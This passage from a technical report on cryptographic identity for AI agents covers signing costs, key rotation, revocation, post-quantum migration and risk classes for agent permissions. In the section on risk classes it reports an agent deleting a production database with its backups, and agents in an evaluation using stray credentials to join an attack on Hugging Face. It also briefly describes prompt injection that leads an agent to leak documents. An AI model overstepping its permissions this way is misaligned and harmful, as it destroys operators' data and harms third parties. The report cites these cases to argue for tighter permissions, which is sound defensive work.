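| Tool on another machine in the region | About 30 ms (estimated) | 0.6% |
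| Language model | About 1,000 ms | 0.02% |

A tool that does real work takes longer than the test tool. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, typical calls to file, database and messaging tools took 12.4 ms over a direct connection and 23.7 ms over HTTP. Signing would add less than 2% to either time.

Signing 10,000 actions takes 1.02 seconds of processor time on the agent's machine, and checking the signatures takes 0.89 seconds on the receiver's, for a total of 1.91 seconds. If the receiver also signs its responses, the total doubles to about 3.8 seconds. Even at a generous $1 per hour of processor time, 1.91 seconds costs about a twentieth of a cent. If each action follows a one-second model call, the model calls take about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

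The exception is an agent that writes a script and lets it run. Suppose the purchasing agent's script queries a local stock database 100,000 times over a direct connection, without calling the model again. The connection would take about one second in total, and signing and checking every query would add 19 seconds. A hash chain would be much faster. Rajagopalan and Rao report less than 0.015 ms for each update, so the script could chain all 100,000 records in less than 1.5 seconds and sign only the last hash.

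Some related checks take far longer than an ordinary signature. Zhou also tested a signature that lets an agent prove its certificate is valid while hiding parts of it, such as its list of tools. This might suit a manufacturer that doesn't want its supplier to know which software it uses. Making the proof takes 14.7 ms and checking it takes 13.8 ms, about 140 times as long as checking an ordinary certificate. Rajagopalan and Rao report that asking a language model to judge whether a request is safe takes 150 to 500 ms. An operator worried about delays should look at these checks before removing any signatures.

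### Twenty agents and one chip

Sambrook and Sovio measured the effect of moving the key into hardware. Their signing gateway can switch keystores without code changes, so they ran it with a software keystore and then with a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a small security chip found in many computers. They had up to twenty agents sign at once, each making five requests. They turned off the gateway's language-model judge for this comparison, so the table leaves it out.

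| | Software keystore | TPM chip |
|---|---|---|
| One signature, with the keystore ready | About 1 ms | 341 ms |
| First signature, including time to open a session | About 44 ms | About 1.34 s |
| Average request with 1 agent | 46 ms | 1.3 s |
| Average request with 5 agents | 61 ms | 6.0 s |
| Average request with 10 agents | 77 ms | 10.9 s |
| Average request with 20 agents | 168 ms | 31.1 s |
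| Failed signing requests with 20 agents | None | 67 of 100 |

With one agent, the average request took about as long as a first signature. This suggests that most requests opened a new session with the keystore, and that keeping the session open could cut the TPM's time from 1.3 seconds to about 0.35.

Reusing sessions would shorten the queue but not remove it, because the agents share one chip. The TPM setup completed at most 0.47 requests per second, compared with more than 19 for the software keystore. Running twenty agents made them wait longer and also cut the TPM setup's total rate to 0.27 requests per second.

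The failures came from a time limit elsewhere in the gateway. Each agent started with a session token that was valid for 300 seconds and tried to make all five requests with it. With twenty agents, a single signature took as long as 178.7 seconds. Two waits that long total more than 300 seconds, so tokens expired while agents still had documents to sign. The gateway then refused the requests with an error message that the agent had used up its quota or its token had expired.

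An administrator who saw that error would probably look for a wrong permission or an attempted attack, when the real cause was a slow chip. Recording how long each request waited for the keystore would make the cause easier to find. The failures were at least safe, because the gateway refused valid requests but didn't approve any invalid ones. However, an agent that started again after each refusal would make the queue longer.

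The prototype cannot renew a session while an agent waits or slow down new requests when the chip falls behind, so Sambrook and Sovio suggest longer sessions or fewer agents per chip as workarounds. A longer session would also give an intruder more time to misuse it.

The 341 ms figure is reliable for this chip, an Infineon SLB9670, signing with an older algorithm, RSA-2048, because it comes from 20 trials that varied by only a few milliseconds. It doesn't apply to other chips or algorithms, and Sambrook and Sovio give no separate timing for ECDSA, which their gateway also supports. The 67% failure rate is even more specific to the experiment. Most of the failures might have disappeared with two requests per agent instead of five, or with a 20-minute session. An operator could also avoid the queue by running agents on separate machines, each with its own chip.

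In other systems too, a device that handles one request at a time can probably cause failures in a part that was working correctly, even if the device is not a security chip. When Sambrook and Sovio turned on the language-model judge and went back to the software keystore, the average request with twenty agents took 23.6 seconds because all the agents shared one judge on one graphics card.

These delays matter less for the pump order than for routine queries, because a supplier can wait 1.3 seconds, and perhaps even 31, for a $36,000 order. Sambrook and Sovio designed the gateway for infrequent, valuable signatures, such as those on documents and software releases, and advise against using it to sign every request to a service.

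### What key services charge

If a TPM can't make enough signatures, an operator can rent a *hardware security module* (HSM), a device built to protect keys and use them quickly. The Key Management Service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds many customers' keys in shared HSMs. It charges $1 per key per month, plus $0.15 for every 10,000 signatures with elliptic-curve keys, the type that ECDSA uses. AWS also rents out whole HSMs through its CloudHSM service for $1.60 an hour each. Renting two, so that one can take over if the other fails, costs $2,380.80 for a 31-day month.

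Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* gives an example with lower rates of $0.06 per key version per month and $0.03 per 10,000 signatures. A key version is a single key, and replacing it creates another version. Google charges a flat monthly fee for an HSM that serves a single customer. The two companies' basic rates may not buy the same level of hardware protection.

| Monthly use | AWS | Google Cloud |
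|---|---|---|
| 1 key, 100,000 signatures | $2.50 | $0.36 |
| 1 key, 1 million signatures | $16 | $3.06 |
| 1,000 keys, 1 million signatures | $1,015 | $63 |

The number of keys affects the bill much more than the number of signatures. A manufacturer that gives each of 1,000 agents its own AWS key pays $1,000 a month before any of them signs anything. Sharing one key would save $999 a month, but then the supplier couldn't tell which agent had placed an order. The manufacturer could give hardware keys only to the agents that spend money, and short-lived software keys to the rest.

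Rate limits are unlikely to affect most operators. By default, AWS allows a customer 1,000 requests per second across all the customer's elliptic-curve keys, more than 2,000 times the TPM setup's best rate. AWS raised this limit from 500 in July 2024 (AWS, 2024). The same limit applies to ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, though its signatures take up more space. AWS can raise these limits for a customer, but not the limit for keys that the customer keeps in its own CloudHSM devices.

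Checking signatures also counts towards the allowance if the customer asks AWS to do it. In an example from AWS's *Request quotas*, 650 signing requests and 350 verification requests together reach the limit. The supplier can avoid this by checking signatures in its own software, which needs only the public key and takes about 0.09 ms.

A company that signs in bursts could still reach the limit. If 5,000 agents all tried to sign at the start of the hour, their requests would take at least five seconds to go through, and the agents' software would have to retry any that AWS refused. A company that doesn't need evidence for outsiders could instead use message authentication codes, which have a separate limit of 100,000 requests per second in some AWS regions.

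Renting a key also adds a network delay to every signature. If a request to the key service takes about 30 ms, as Rodrigues and Vas estimate for calls within a region, then 10,000 signatures made one after another would take five minutes, instead of one second in local software. The delay would be short compared with a model call, but it rules out a rented key for the script that makes 100,000 stock queries.

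### Costs that no benchmark times

Before an agent can sign anything, someone has to decide that it should have a key. Rajagopalan and Rao's software automatically creates a separate key for each agent and each tool. Under AttestMCP, a tool server's operator must first prove control of the server's internet domain or of the account that publishes its software. Neither set of benchmarks includes this setup work.

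Zhou estimates that a deployment with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls the overhead negligible because each operation takes less than 0.1 ms. The computing time adds up to only about 52 ms a year, but Zhou's design also requires a person or organization to authorize any change in an agent's tools. At five minutes per update, reviews would take 43 hours a year. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions in advance and renewing certificates automatically. This would save most of those hours, but it would weaken the certificate's protection by letting in some updates that nobody had reviewed.

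Signing systems also depend on other services that someone has to run. Rajagopalan and Rao's design needs four:

- a registry of agents and their public keys
- a store of policies
- a service that routes signed requests between networks
- a tamper-evident log

Each of these services needs a backup, because a failure could stop the agents from working. If the registry went down, for example, the supplier couldn't look up the key of an agent it hadn't dealt with before. The operator also has to connect the services to its existing login and monitoring systems, and write an adapter of 200 to 500 lines of code for each agent framework that doesn't already have one.

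Fetching a public key from another machine can take a supplier much longer than checking the signature. If the fetch takes 30 ms, it takes more than 300 times as long as the check. Storing the key locally avoids most of this delay. In AttestMCP, storing the result of a certificate check reduces that step from 4.2 ms to 0.3 ms. But a supplier that relies on a stored key may keep accepting it after the manufacturer has revoked it. Maloyan and Namiot propose refreshing revocation information every hour, so a stolen key could still work for up to an hour after the certificate authority revoked it.

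Storing the text that agents exchange can take far more space than storing the signed log. Zhou's log uses about 250 bytes per entry, so a million actions would take up about 250 MB. Checking every signature and hash in a log of 100,000 entries took 3.46 seconds, which suggests about 35 seconds for a million. However, the entries contain only hashes of what the agents sent and received. To prove to an arbitrator that the order was for 400 pumps, the supplier must also keep the order itself. If each action involved 10 KB of text, a million would need another 10 GB, and the supplier would have to control who could read it and decide when to delete it.

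Staff time is the hardest cost to estimate. Maloyan and Namiot want certificate authorities to revoke a stolen credential within four hours in an emergency, and within a day otherwise. Meeting the four-hour target at night and on weekends requires someone to be on call. They acknowledge that this would burden MCP, where volunteers maintain many of the servers. If a company's paid engineers spent one eight-hour day a month on keys and failed signatures, that would cost $800 at $100 an hour, 50 times what AWS charges for one key and a million signatures.

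An operator that already issues workload credentials has much of what signing requires, including enrolment, an issuing server and a way to cut off a compromised agent. Signing every action would mainly add the work of storing signed records, sharing public keys with other companies and finding out why valid requests fail. An operator that still uses shared API keys would face almost all of the work and expense for the first time, most of it before the first signed order.

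## How often should keys be rotated, and what breaks when they are?

Anyone who copies an agent's signing key can use it until relying parties stop accepting it. *Key rotation* (replacing a key on a schedule or after a suspected theft) shortens that time, but each rotation can break a working system. An operator who automates rotation might sensibly replace a purchasing agent's key several times a day, while one who rotates keys by hand may do better to wait days or months.

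### A rotation in six steps

Suppose the manufacturer publishes its agents' public keys in a list on its website, and the supplier's software stores a copy of the list for up to 24 hours. Orders sometimes wait in a queue for two hours before the supplier's order system checks them. A safe rotation would go like this:

1. Create a new private key with its own identifier, while the agent continues to sign with the old one.
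2. Add the new public key to the list, next to the old one.
3. Wait at least 24 hours, so that every stored copy of the list contains both keys.
4. Switch the agent to the new private key.
5. Keep the old public key on the list for at least two more hours, until the supplier has checked every order signed with it.
6. Remove the old public key from the list and destroy every copy of the old private key, including backups.

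In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (NIST IR 8587), Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) recommend this kind of overlap and advise organizations to automate it. The guidance is for US federal agencies and their cloud providers. NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026, and it was still a draft in May 2026.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| The new key reuses the old identifier | The supplier checks new orders against the old key and rejects them |
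| The agent switches too early | The supplier rejects valid orders for up to 24 hours |
| The operator removes the old public key too early | Orders still in the queue fail |
| The operator never removes the old public key | A thief with the old private key can keep placing orders |
| Nobody archives the old public key | The supplier can't prove an old order to an arbitrator |

On 15 March 2021, an automated cleanup in Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's business login service, removed a key from the published list of signing keys, even though Microsoft had marked that key to be kept for longer than usual. Applications that fetched the new list then rejected tokens signed with the key. Microsoft says it restored the list after about two hours, but that some errors continued for more than 14 hours, partly because applications refreshed their stored copies at different times.

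After a known theft, the manufacturer can't wait a day for stored copies to expire. It can prepare by publishing the public half of a spare key and keeping the private half on a different machine, so that one thief is unlikely to get both private keys. The agent can then switch to the spare immediately. The supplier may still accept the stolen key until it refreshes its list, so the manufacturer should also contact the supplier directly.

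### Choosing how long a key should last

A simple model can help in choosing how often to rotate keys. Let *T* be the lifetime of a key in hours, *s* the number of thefts per hour, *d* the damage a thief does per hour, *q* the probability that a rotation fails, and *k* the damage a failed rotation does.

A theft is equally likely at any point in a key's life, so the thief has *T*/2 hours left on average. Thefts therefore cost *s·d·T*/2 per hour. The operator rotates the key 1/*T* times per hour, so failed rotations cost *q·k/T* per hour. The total is:

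*C* = *s·d·T*/2 + *q·k/T*

A longer key life increases the cost of theft and reduces the cost of failed rotations. The total is lowest where its slope, *s·d*/2 − *q·k/T*², equals zero, which gives:

*T* = √(2*qk*/(*sd*))

The next table applies this to an agent that only collects public price quotes and to the purchasing agent, using made-up inputs.

| | Quote agent, rotated by hand | Purchasing agent, rotated by hand | Purchasing agent, rotated automatically |
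|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years |
| Damage per hour | $0.10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance that a rotation fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of a failure | $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Best key life | 123 days | 3.9 days | 9.4 hours |
| Expected cost per year | $30 | $9,360 | $936 |

For the quote agent, one theft in ten years is a rate of 1/87,600 per hour, so *sd* is $0.10/87,600. Since 2*qk* is $10, *T* is the square root of 8,760,000, or about 2,960 hours.

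The inputs are hard to estimate, but *T* doesn't need to be exact. If one input is wrong by a factor of four, *T* is wrong by a factor of two, which raises the total cost by only 25%. Adding the labor cost of each rotation to *qk* accounts for staff time. If rotating the purchasing agent's key by hand takes an hour at $100, the best key life increases from 3.9 to 6.8 days.

A larger problem is the model's assumption that nobody notices a theft before the next rotation. Suppose the manufacturer always notices a false order within 24 hours and immediately revokes the key. Rotating by hand every 3.9 days would then reduce a thief's average time with the key from 24 hours to about 21, which would save roughly $300 a year but cost $4,680 in failed rotations. If the manufacturer always detects thefts within *D* hours, scheduled rotation is worthwhile only when the formula gives a *T* shorter than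 *D*. Automatic rotation every 9.4 hours meets this condition, but manual rotation every 3.9 days doesn't.

Rotation also does little against an intruder who stays on the agent's machine. The agent needs access to its new key, so an intruder with the same access can copy each new key as it arrives. However short *T* is, the damage continues until someone removes the intruder, and more frequent rotation only adds failures. The operator should therefore move the agent to a clean machine before giving it a new key. Rotation does little for keys in a hardware keystore either, since the intruder can request signatures with the new key.

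### When a thief has the issuer's key

A thief who steals the purchasing agent's key can place orders as that agent. Losing an issuer's signing key is far more dangerous, because the issuer, such as a SPIRE server or an OAuth authorization server, uses it to sign the credentials of every agent it serves. A thief who has that key can forge a credential for any of those agents, or for one that doesn't exist, with any permission the issuer can grant.

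This happened to Microsoft in 2023. A group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, the group forged login tokens using a Microsoft signing key created in 2016. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The accounts belonged to people, but many agents log in with the same kind of signed token.

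Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It rotated this type of key by hand, but stopped that year after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alert to warn staff that a key was getting old. In the model's terms, Microsoft avoided the risk of a failed rotation but accepted more risk from keeping a key in use too long.

The key was also supposed to work only for consumer email. Microsoft's software didn't properly distinguish consumer keys from business keys, so the forged tokens opened business accounts too.

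Rotation might not have prevented the intrusion. When the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. If the group had copied the key before its planned retirement date, retiring it on time would have made it useless by 2023. But if the group still had access to wherever Microsoft kept its keys, it could have stolen the replacement too. Checking that each key was allowed to sign for business accounts would have protected those accounts from any stolen consumer key.

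Galluzzo makes the same two recommendations in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*. Organizations should destroy keys once they rotate them out of use, and systems should check that a token's signing key is meant for that system. The NIST draft also recommends limits on how long an issuer should use a signing key:

| Issuer | Longest recommended use |
|---|---|
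| Cloud provider using the same keys for several customers | 30 days |
| Cloud provider using separate keys for each customer | 3 months |
| Organization running its own system on its premises | 1 year |

The limits are shorter where a stolen key would expose more customers. For government systems rated moderate or high risk, Galluzzo and Regenscheid also require hardware-based protection for these keys. High-risk systems must use a hardware security module.

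If one issuer serves 1,000 purchasing agents, a stolen key and a failed rotation each cost 1,000 times as much. These increases cancel out in the model's formula for the best key life, which stays at 9.4 hours with automatic rotation. But the expected cost rises from $936 to $936,000 a year, so it is worth spending much more to protect the key and test the rotation process. If a hardware security module made theft 100 times rarer, the best key life would increase tenfold, to about four days, and the expected cost would fall to $93,600 a year.

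Not all identity software can rotate issuer keys automatically. In *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (January 2026), Łaskawiec compared the draft with Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, and found that automatic rotation was still a feature request. Operators using software without this feature would have to write and test their own rotation scripts, which could fail.

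### Canceling a credential before it expires

*Revocation* makes a credential invalid before it expires. It can be slow because a supplier can check a signed token without contacting the issuer, and so may not learn that the issuer has canceled it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that cutting off every access token belonging to a compromised user may be technically impossible. They recommend that tokens generally last no more than an hour, so that the issuer can stop a compromised agent by refusing to renew its token.

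The supplier and the issuer have several ways to limit the use of a stolen token:

| Method | How long a stolen token could still work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer refuses to renew a one-hour token | Up to an hour | A thief can do a lot in an hour |
| The supplier downloads a list of canceled tokens every 10 minutes | About 10 minutes | The supplier needs a fallback if the download fails |
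| The supplier asks the issuer about every request | Almost no time | Every request depends on the issuer |
| The issuer provides a new single-use token for each order | Until someone uses it | Every order depends on the issuer |

If the supplier fails to download the latest list of canceled tokens, it could keep using the previous list for price quotes but refuse large orders until it gets a new one.

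Canceling an issuer's key can take longer because other systems may have stored the results of earlier checks. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key but also had to clear stored data from several other systems to ensure that credentials based on it stopped working.

### When credentials expire or the issuer fails

An agent can stop working if nobody renews its certificate. This is a particular danger with certificates that last a year, because the person who installed one may have left by the time it expires. If certificates renew automatically every few hours, staff find out sooner when the renewal process breaks. The software should renew a certificate well before it expires and alert someone if that fails, so that staff have time to fix the problem.

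Short-lived credentials also make every agent depend on the issuer. Suppose 1,000 agents have one-hour tokens and renew them every 30 minutes, at evenly spread times. If the issuer fails, all the agents can continue for 30 minutes. Half will have stopped after 45 minutes, and all will have stopped after an hour. With 24-hour tokens renewed every 12 hours, only about a sixth would have stopped after a 14-hour outage, but a thief could use a copied token for up to a day.

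Longer-lived tokens wouldn't have helped in the Azure outage, because applications rejected even tokens that hadn't expired. They also don't help an agent that starts during an outage and has no token yet. An operator can reduce this risk by running a second issuer in another location, if the two don't share a network, database or configuration.

When an issuer recovers from an outage, hundreds of stopped agents may request new tokens at once and overload it again. Each agent should wait a random time before retrying. A hardware keystore can also be overloaded without an outage, as the signing gateway's failures with twenty agents showed.

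### Lost keys and shared keys

Losing a key usually causes only a short interruption if the agent's name is separate from its key. If the purchasing agent's machine breaks down, the manufacturer's issuer can issue a new key for the same name, so the supplier can still recognize the agent.

Some designs instead treat the public key, or a hash of it, as the agent's identity. If such an agent loses its private key, it can't sign a message naming a replacement, so everyone it has dealt with will treat it as a new agent when it starts using a new key. A hardware keystore makes losing the key more likely, because the operator can't back up a key that never leaves the device.

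An operator can register a recovery key from the start and keep it offline. Alternatively, someone else can vouch for the new key. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card with separate signatures covering an agent's developer, code, operator and setting. In principle, those who signed the original card could sign a new one for the same agent. Either method creates another target for attackers, because anyone who controls the recovery process can take over the agent's identity.

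Rotating a key is harder when copies of an agent share it. If 50 copies of a purchasing agent use one key, the operator has to deliver the new key to all 50 before retiring the old one. If each copy has a 1% chance of missing the update, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will. Revoking a key stolen from one copy also stops all 50. Giving each copy its own key avoids both problems.

Backups can also bring back retired keys. Suppose an administrator restores the purchasing agent from last month's backup, and the restored copy starts signing with a key that the manufacturer has since retired. The supplier should reject orders signed with that key. It should also report the key's identifier to the manufacturer, because Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that attempts to use a retired key can indicate a mistake or an attack.

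### Replacing the algorithm

An operator may also have to replace keys because their algorithm is no longer safe. If an attacker can calculate a private key from the public key, a new key of the same type is equally weak. Frequent rotation would help only if the calculation took longer than the key was in use. For example, if each key took a week to break, a purchasing agent's key that changed every day might remain safe, but an issuer's key that lasted a year would not.

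A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the digital signatures that most agents use today, including ECDSA and Ed25519. NIST has standardized *post-quantum* replacements based on different mathematics, among them ML-DSA. Slides by Regenscheid (2026) give the size of its smallest version, ML-DSA-44:

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| One signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
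| Signatures on a million actions | 64 MB | 2.42 GB |
| A million entries in a signed log like Zhou's | 250 MB | About 2.6 GB |

The extra 2.4 GB would cost only a few cents a month to store. Batching 1,024 actions into each Merkle tree reduces the number of signatures for a million actions to 977, which take up about 2.4 MB.

The size of each request could cause more trouble. A DPoP request that used ML-DSA-44 throughout would include the agent's public key, its signature on the proof and the issuer's signature on the token, which together take up 6,152 bytes. Encoding them for HTTP adds at least a third, which takes them past the 8 KB limit that some web servers set for all of a request's headers. Those servers would reject the request until an administrator raised the limit.

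Changing algorithms follows the same six steps as an ordinary rotation, but the wait is much longer. A supplier's software may need an upgrade before it can check an ML-DSA signature, and a manufacturer with 500 suppliers can't make them all upgrade at once. In the meantime, the manufacturer's agents can sign each order with both the old and new algorithms. A supplier that has upgraded should require the new signature, because if it accepts either one, an attacker who can forge the old signature can leave out the new one.

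NIST uses the term *crypto agility* for the ability to replace algorithms without losing security or interrupting operations. It also lets an operator respond if the replacement turns out to be weak. That possibility drew attention on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems related to ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms. It also advises using the highest security level each application can support, which for ML-DSA nearly doubles signature length.

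Two days later, the US National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their migration immediately. The NSA (2026) said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and called these, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two statements are compatible because replacing cryptography takes years, so operators have to start well before an attack becomes practical.

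On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to speed up their plans, starting with high-risk systems. Its earlier draft timetable discouraged quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and prohibited them after 2035. NIST now plans a faster schedule but hasn't announced the dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. An executive order from June 2026 already requires post-quantum signatures on designated federal systems by the end of 2031.

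On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both companies moved the deadline for migrating their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They didn't name the affected algorithms, so an operator can't tell whether its agents' keys use them.

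That uncertainty is a good reason to start with an inventory of keys and algorithms, as the NSA advises. Message authentication codes with strong keys can stay, because NIST still approves them. Short-lived agent credentials should be fairly easy to replace once the issuer and the relying parties support ML-DSA. Signed records that a company may need as evidence for many years need separate attention, because someone might later be able to forge an order dated 2026. The supplier can guard against this by hashing its existing archive, signing the hash with ML-DSA and giving the manufacturer a copy now.

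Hardware is likely to be the slowest part to change. The NSA warns that some devices' built-in algorithms may be difficult or impossible to update, which could force owners to replace the equipment. A manufacturer buying hardware keystores for its agents should therefore check that they support ML-DSA or that the vendor can add it in an update.

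## How should the riskiest action an agent may take set its identity requirements?

An operator should set an agent's identity requirements by the worst action its permissions allow, not by what it usually does. Suppose the purchasing agent collects 2,000 quotes a month and places four orders. A bearer token could be enough for collecting quotes, but if the same token also permits orders, a thief who copies it will order pumps for delivery to another address rather than ask for quotes.

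An attacker who steers an agent also chooses its action. Muruaga (2026) therefore argues in *Bounded Agents* that the agent's permissions matter more than the model's resistance to manipulation. For example, text that an agent reads might trick it into leaking a document in a message outside the company, but only if the agent can send such messages.

Muruaga cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models that succeeded at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others have asked NIST to call for at least one fixed check outside the model, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

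Sometimes the agent picks the worst action by itself. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

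The operator also has to count permissions that nobody meant to grant. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found valid credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and about 700 of them joined an attack on it. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes this case and a slower problem called identity drift, in which an agent's capabilities grow while its authorization level stays the same. An operator should search for stray credentials before grading an agent, and grade it again whenever it gets a new tool.

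### Four risk classes

An action's *risk class* is a rating of how much harm the action could do. The dollar limits below suit a medium-sized manufacturer, and a bank or a two-person company would choose different ones.

| Risk class | Can someone undo it? | Largest loss | Data exposed | People affected | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing to undo | Negligible | Public or routine | Almost nobody | Asking for a quote; checking a stock level |
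| Reversible change | Yes, quickly and cheaply | $1,000 | Internal | One team | Saving a draft order; reserving pumps with free cancellation |
| Costly to reverse | Yes, with money or another party's consent | $100,000 | Confidential | One department, or a few customers | Ordering $36,000 worth of pumps; changing code in a live service |
| Irreversible or severe | No, or only in part | Over $100,000 | Regulated data or master keys | Thousands, or anyone's safety | Deleting a database and its backups; publishing a package that thousands install |

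An action's class is its highest score in any column. If *r*, *l*, *s* and *n* are its scores from 1 to 4 for reversibility, loss, sensitivity of data and number of people, its class is max(*r*, *l*, *s*, *n*). The agent's class is the highest class among the actions it is permitted to take.

The maximum matters because an average can understate a serious risk. The pump order might score 3 for reversibility, 3 for loss, 2 for data and 1 for people. Its average is 2.25, which rounds down to 2, the level for a reversible change, even though returning the 400 pumps would cost money.

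Two kinds of action are easy to grade too low. Reading the payroll file changes nothing, but the company can't take back a leaked copy, so the grade has to depend on how sensitive the data is. An order with free cancellation for 24 hours is reversible only if somebody notices it in time. If the agent can place it on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the order belongs in the third class.

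### What published schemes grade

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The last column of the table shows its scores for a typical agent that handles purchases and payments.

| Dimension | What scores 1 | What scores 3 | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 |
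| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third parties' systems | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user | The enterprise or the public | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 |
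| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Regulated or most valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Builds up across sessions | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained | Several tools or external paths | 1 |

ARC puts an agent in Tier 3, the highest, if any of its scores is 3 or if it is fully autonomous, meaning a person can only watch. Otherwise, a highest score of 2 means Tier 2, and all 1s mean Tier 1. A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member. ARC also moves an agent to Tier 2 if its average score reaches 1.5, but this never changes the result, because an average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or higher. In practice, ARC is a worst-case rule, much like the one for actions above.

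The payment agent's scores total 15 and average 1.25, which puts it in Tier 2. This seems to conflict with ARC's own definitions. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that executes purchases and payments, yet give it 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. A score of 3 would move it to Tier 3. With a score of 1, it is in the same tier as a code-completion tool and below a question-answering agent, which reaches Tier 3 because it may read regulated data. Liu and colleagues call the scores illustrative, admit that scoring is subjective, and say that Tier 2 is arguably the lowest possible level for a transaction agent that serves customers.

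A larger difficulty for choosing credentials is that ARC grades the agent's properties, not its individual actions. An agent that only asks suppliers for quotes scores 3 for system reach because it contacts other companies' systems, and so does an agent that orders pumps from the same suppliers. Both are in Tier 3, so the operator can't use the tier to decide which one needs a signature on every request. ARC's controls, which range from audit logs in Tier 1 to kill switches in Tier 2 and outside validation in Tier 3, don't address authentication either.

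Still, ARC avoids a mistake that Muruaga's otherwise more detailed design allows. That design scores an action's impact as a weighted sum of its irreversibility, its blast radius and the sensitivity of its data, each between 0 and 1, and requires approval above a threshold. With equal weights, an irreversible payment that scores 1, 0.2 and 0.1 has an impact of 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 would let it through without approval. An operator who uses such a sum should add a rule that any single high score also requires approval.

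NIST's SP 800-63-4, the US government's digital identity guidelines, comes closer to matching proof of identity to the harm an impostor could do. An organization rates that potential harm low, moderate or high, and picks *assurance levels* to match. Separate scales from 1 to 3 cover how well someone's identity was checked at enrolment, how they log in, and how one system confirms their identity to another. On the login scale, a password can be enough for level 1. Level 2 requires two different factors, such as a password and a phone. Level 3 requires a private key that can't be exported and a login method that resists phishing.

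NIST wrote these levels for people, and some of the requirements don't suit agents. Two factors protect a person because a thief rarely gets both the password and the phone. If an agent keeps a password and a key in the same folder, one theft takes both. Level 3 also requires a deliberate act by the user, such as touching the device, which an agent working overnight can't perform.

Even so, starting from the harm also applies to agents. NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agents lists SP 800-63-4 as a possible reference point, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. The Technology Policy Institute found a consensus in the filings that SP 800-63-4's guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

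Cube Commons' *Docket NIST-2025-0035*, a comment to NIST, proposes basing identity requirements directly on a federal system's impact rating. Systems rated moderate would require an identity tied to a token for each session, and those rated high would require certificates. This is simple to apply, but it never requires more than arrangement 3, even for the most dangerous systems. It also applies one requirement to the whole system, so a request to read one harmless record would need the same proof as a request to delete every record.

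In October 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's starting point in ten tenets, which Biometric Update describes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when an action carries more risk. What the agent is allowed to do should stay separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should go into a record it can't alter.

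NIST expects organizations to apply the ten tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its operating environment, and the data, tools and skills it can use. This supports basing identity requirements on permissions, since the criterion covers everything an agent can use, not just what it usually uses. But the tenets don't define risk levels or specify a credential for each. NIST also concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans a practice guide with worked examples. In November, the center's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still included an invitation to comment.

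### Writing policy against the strength of a key

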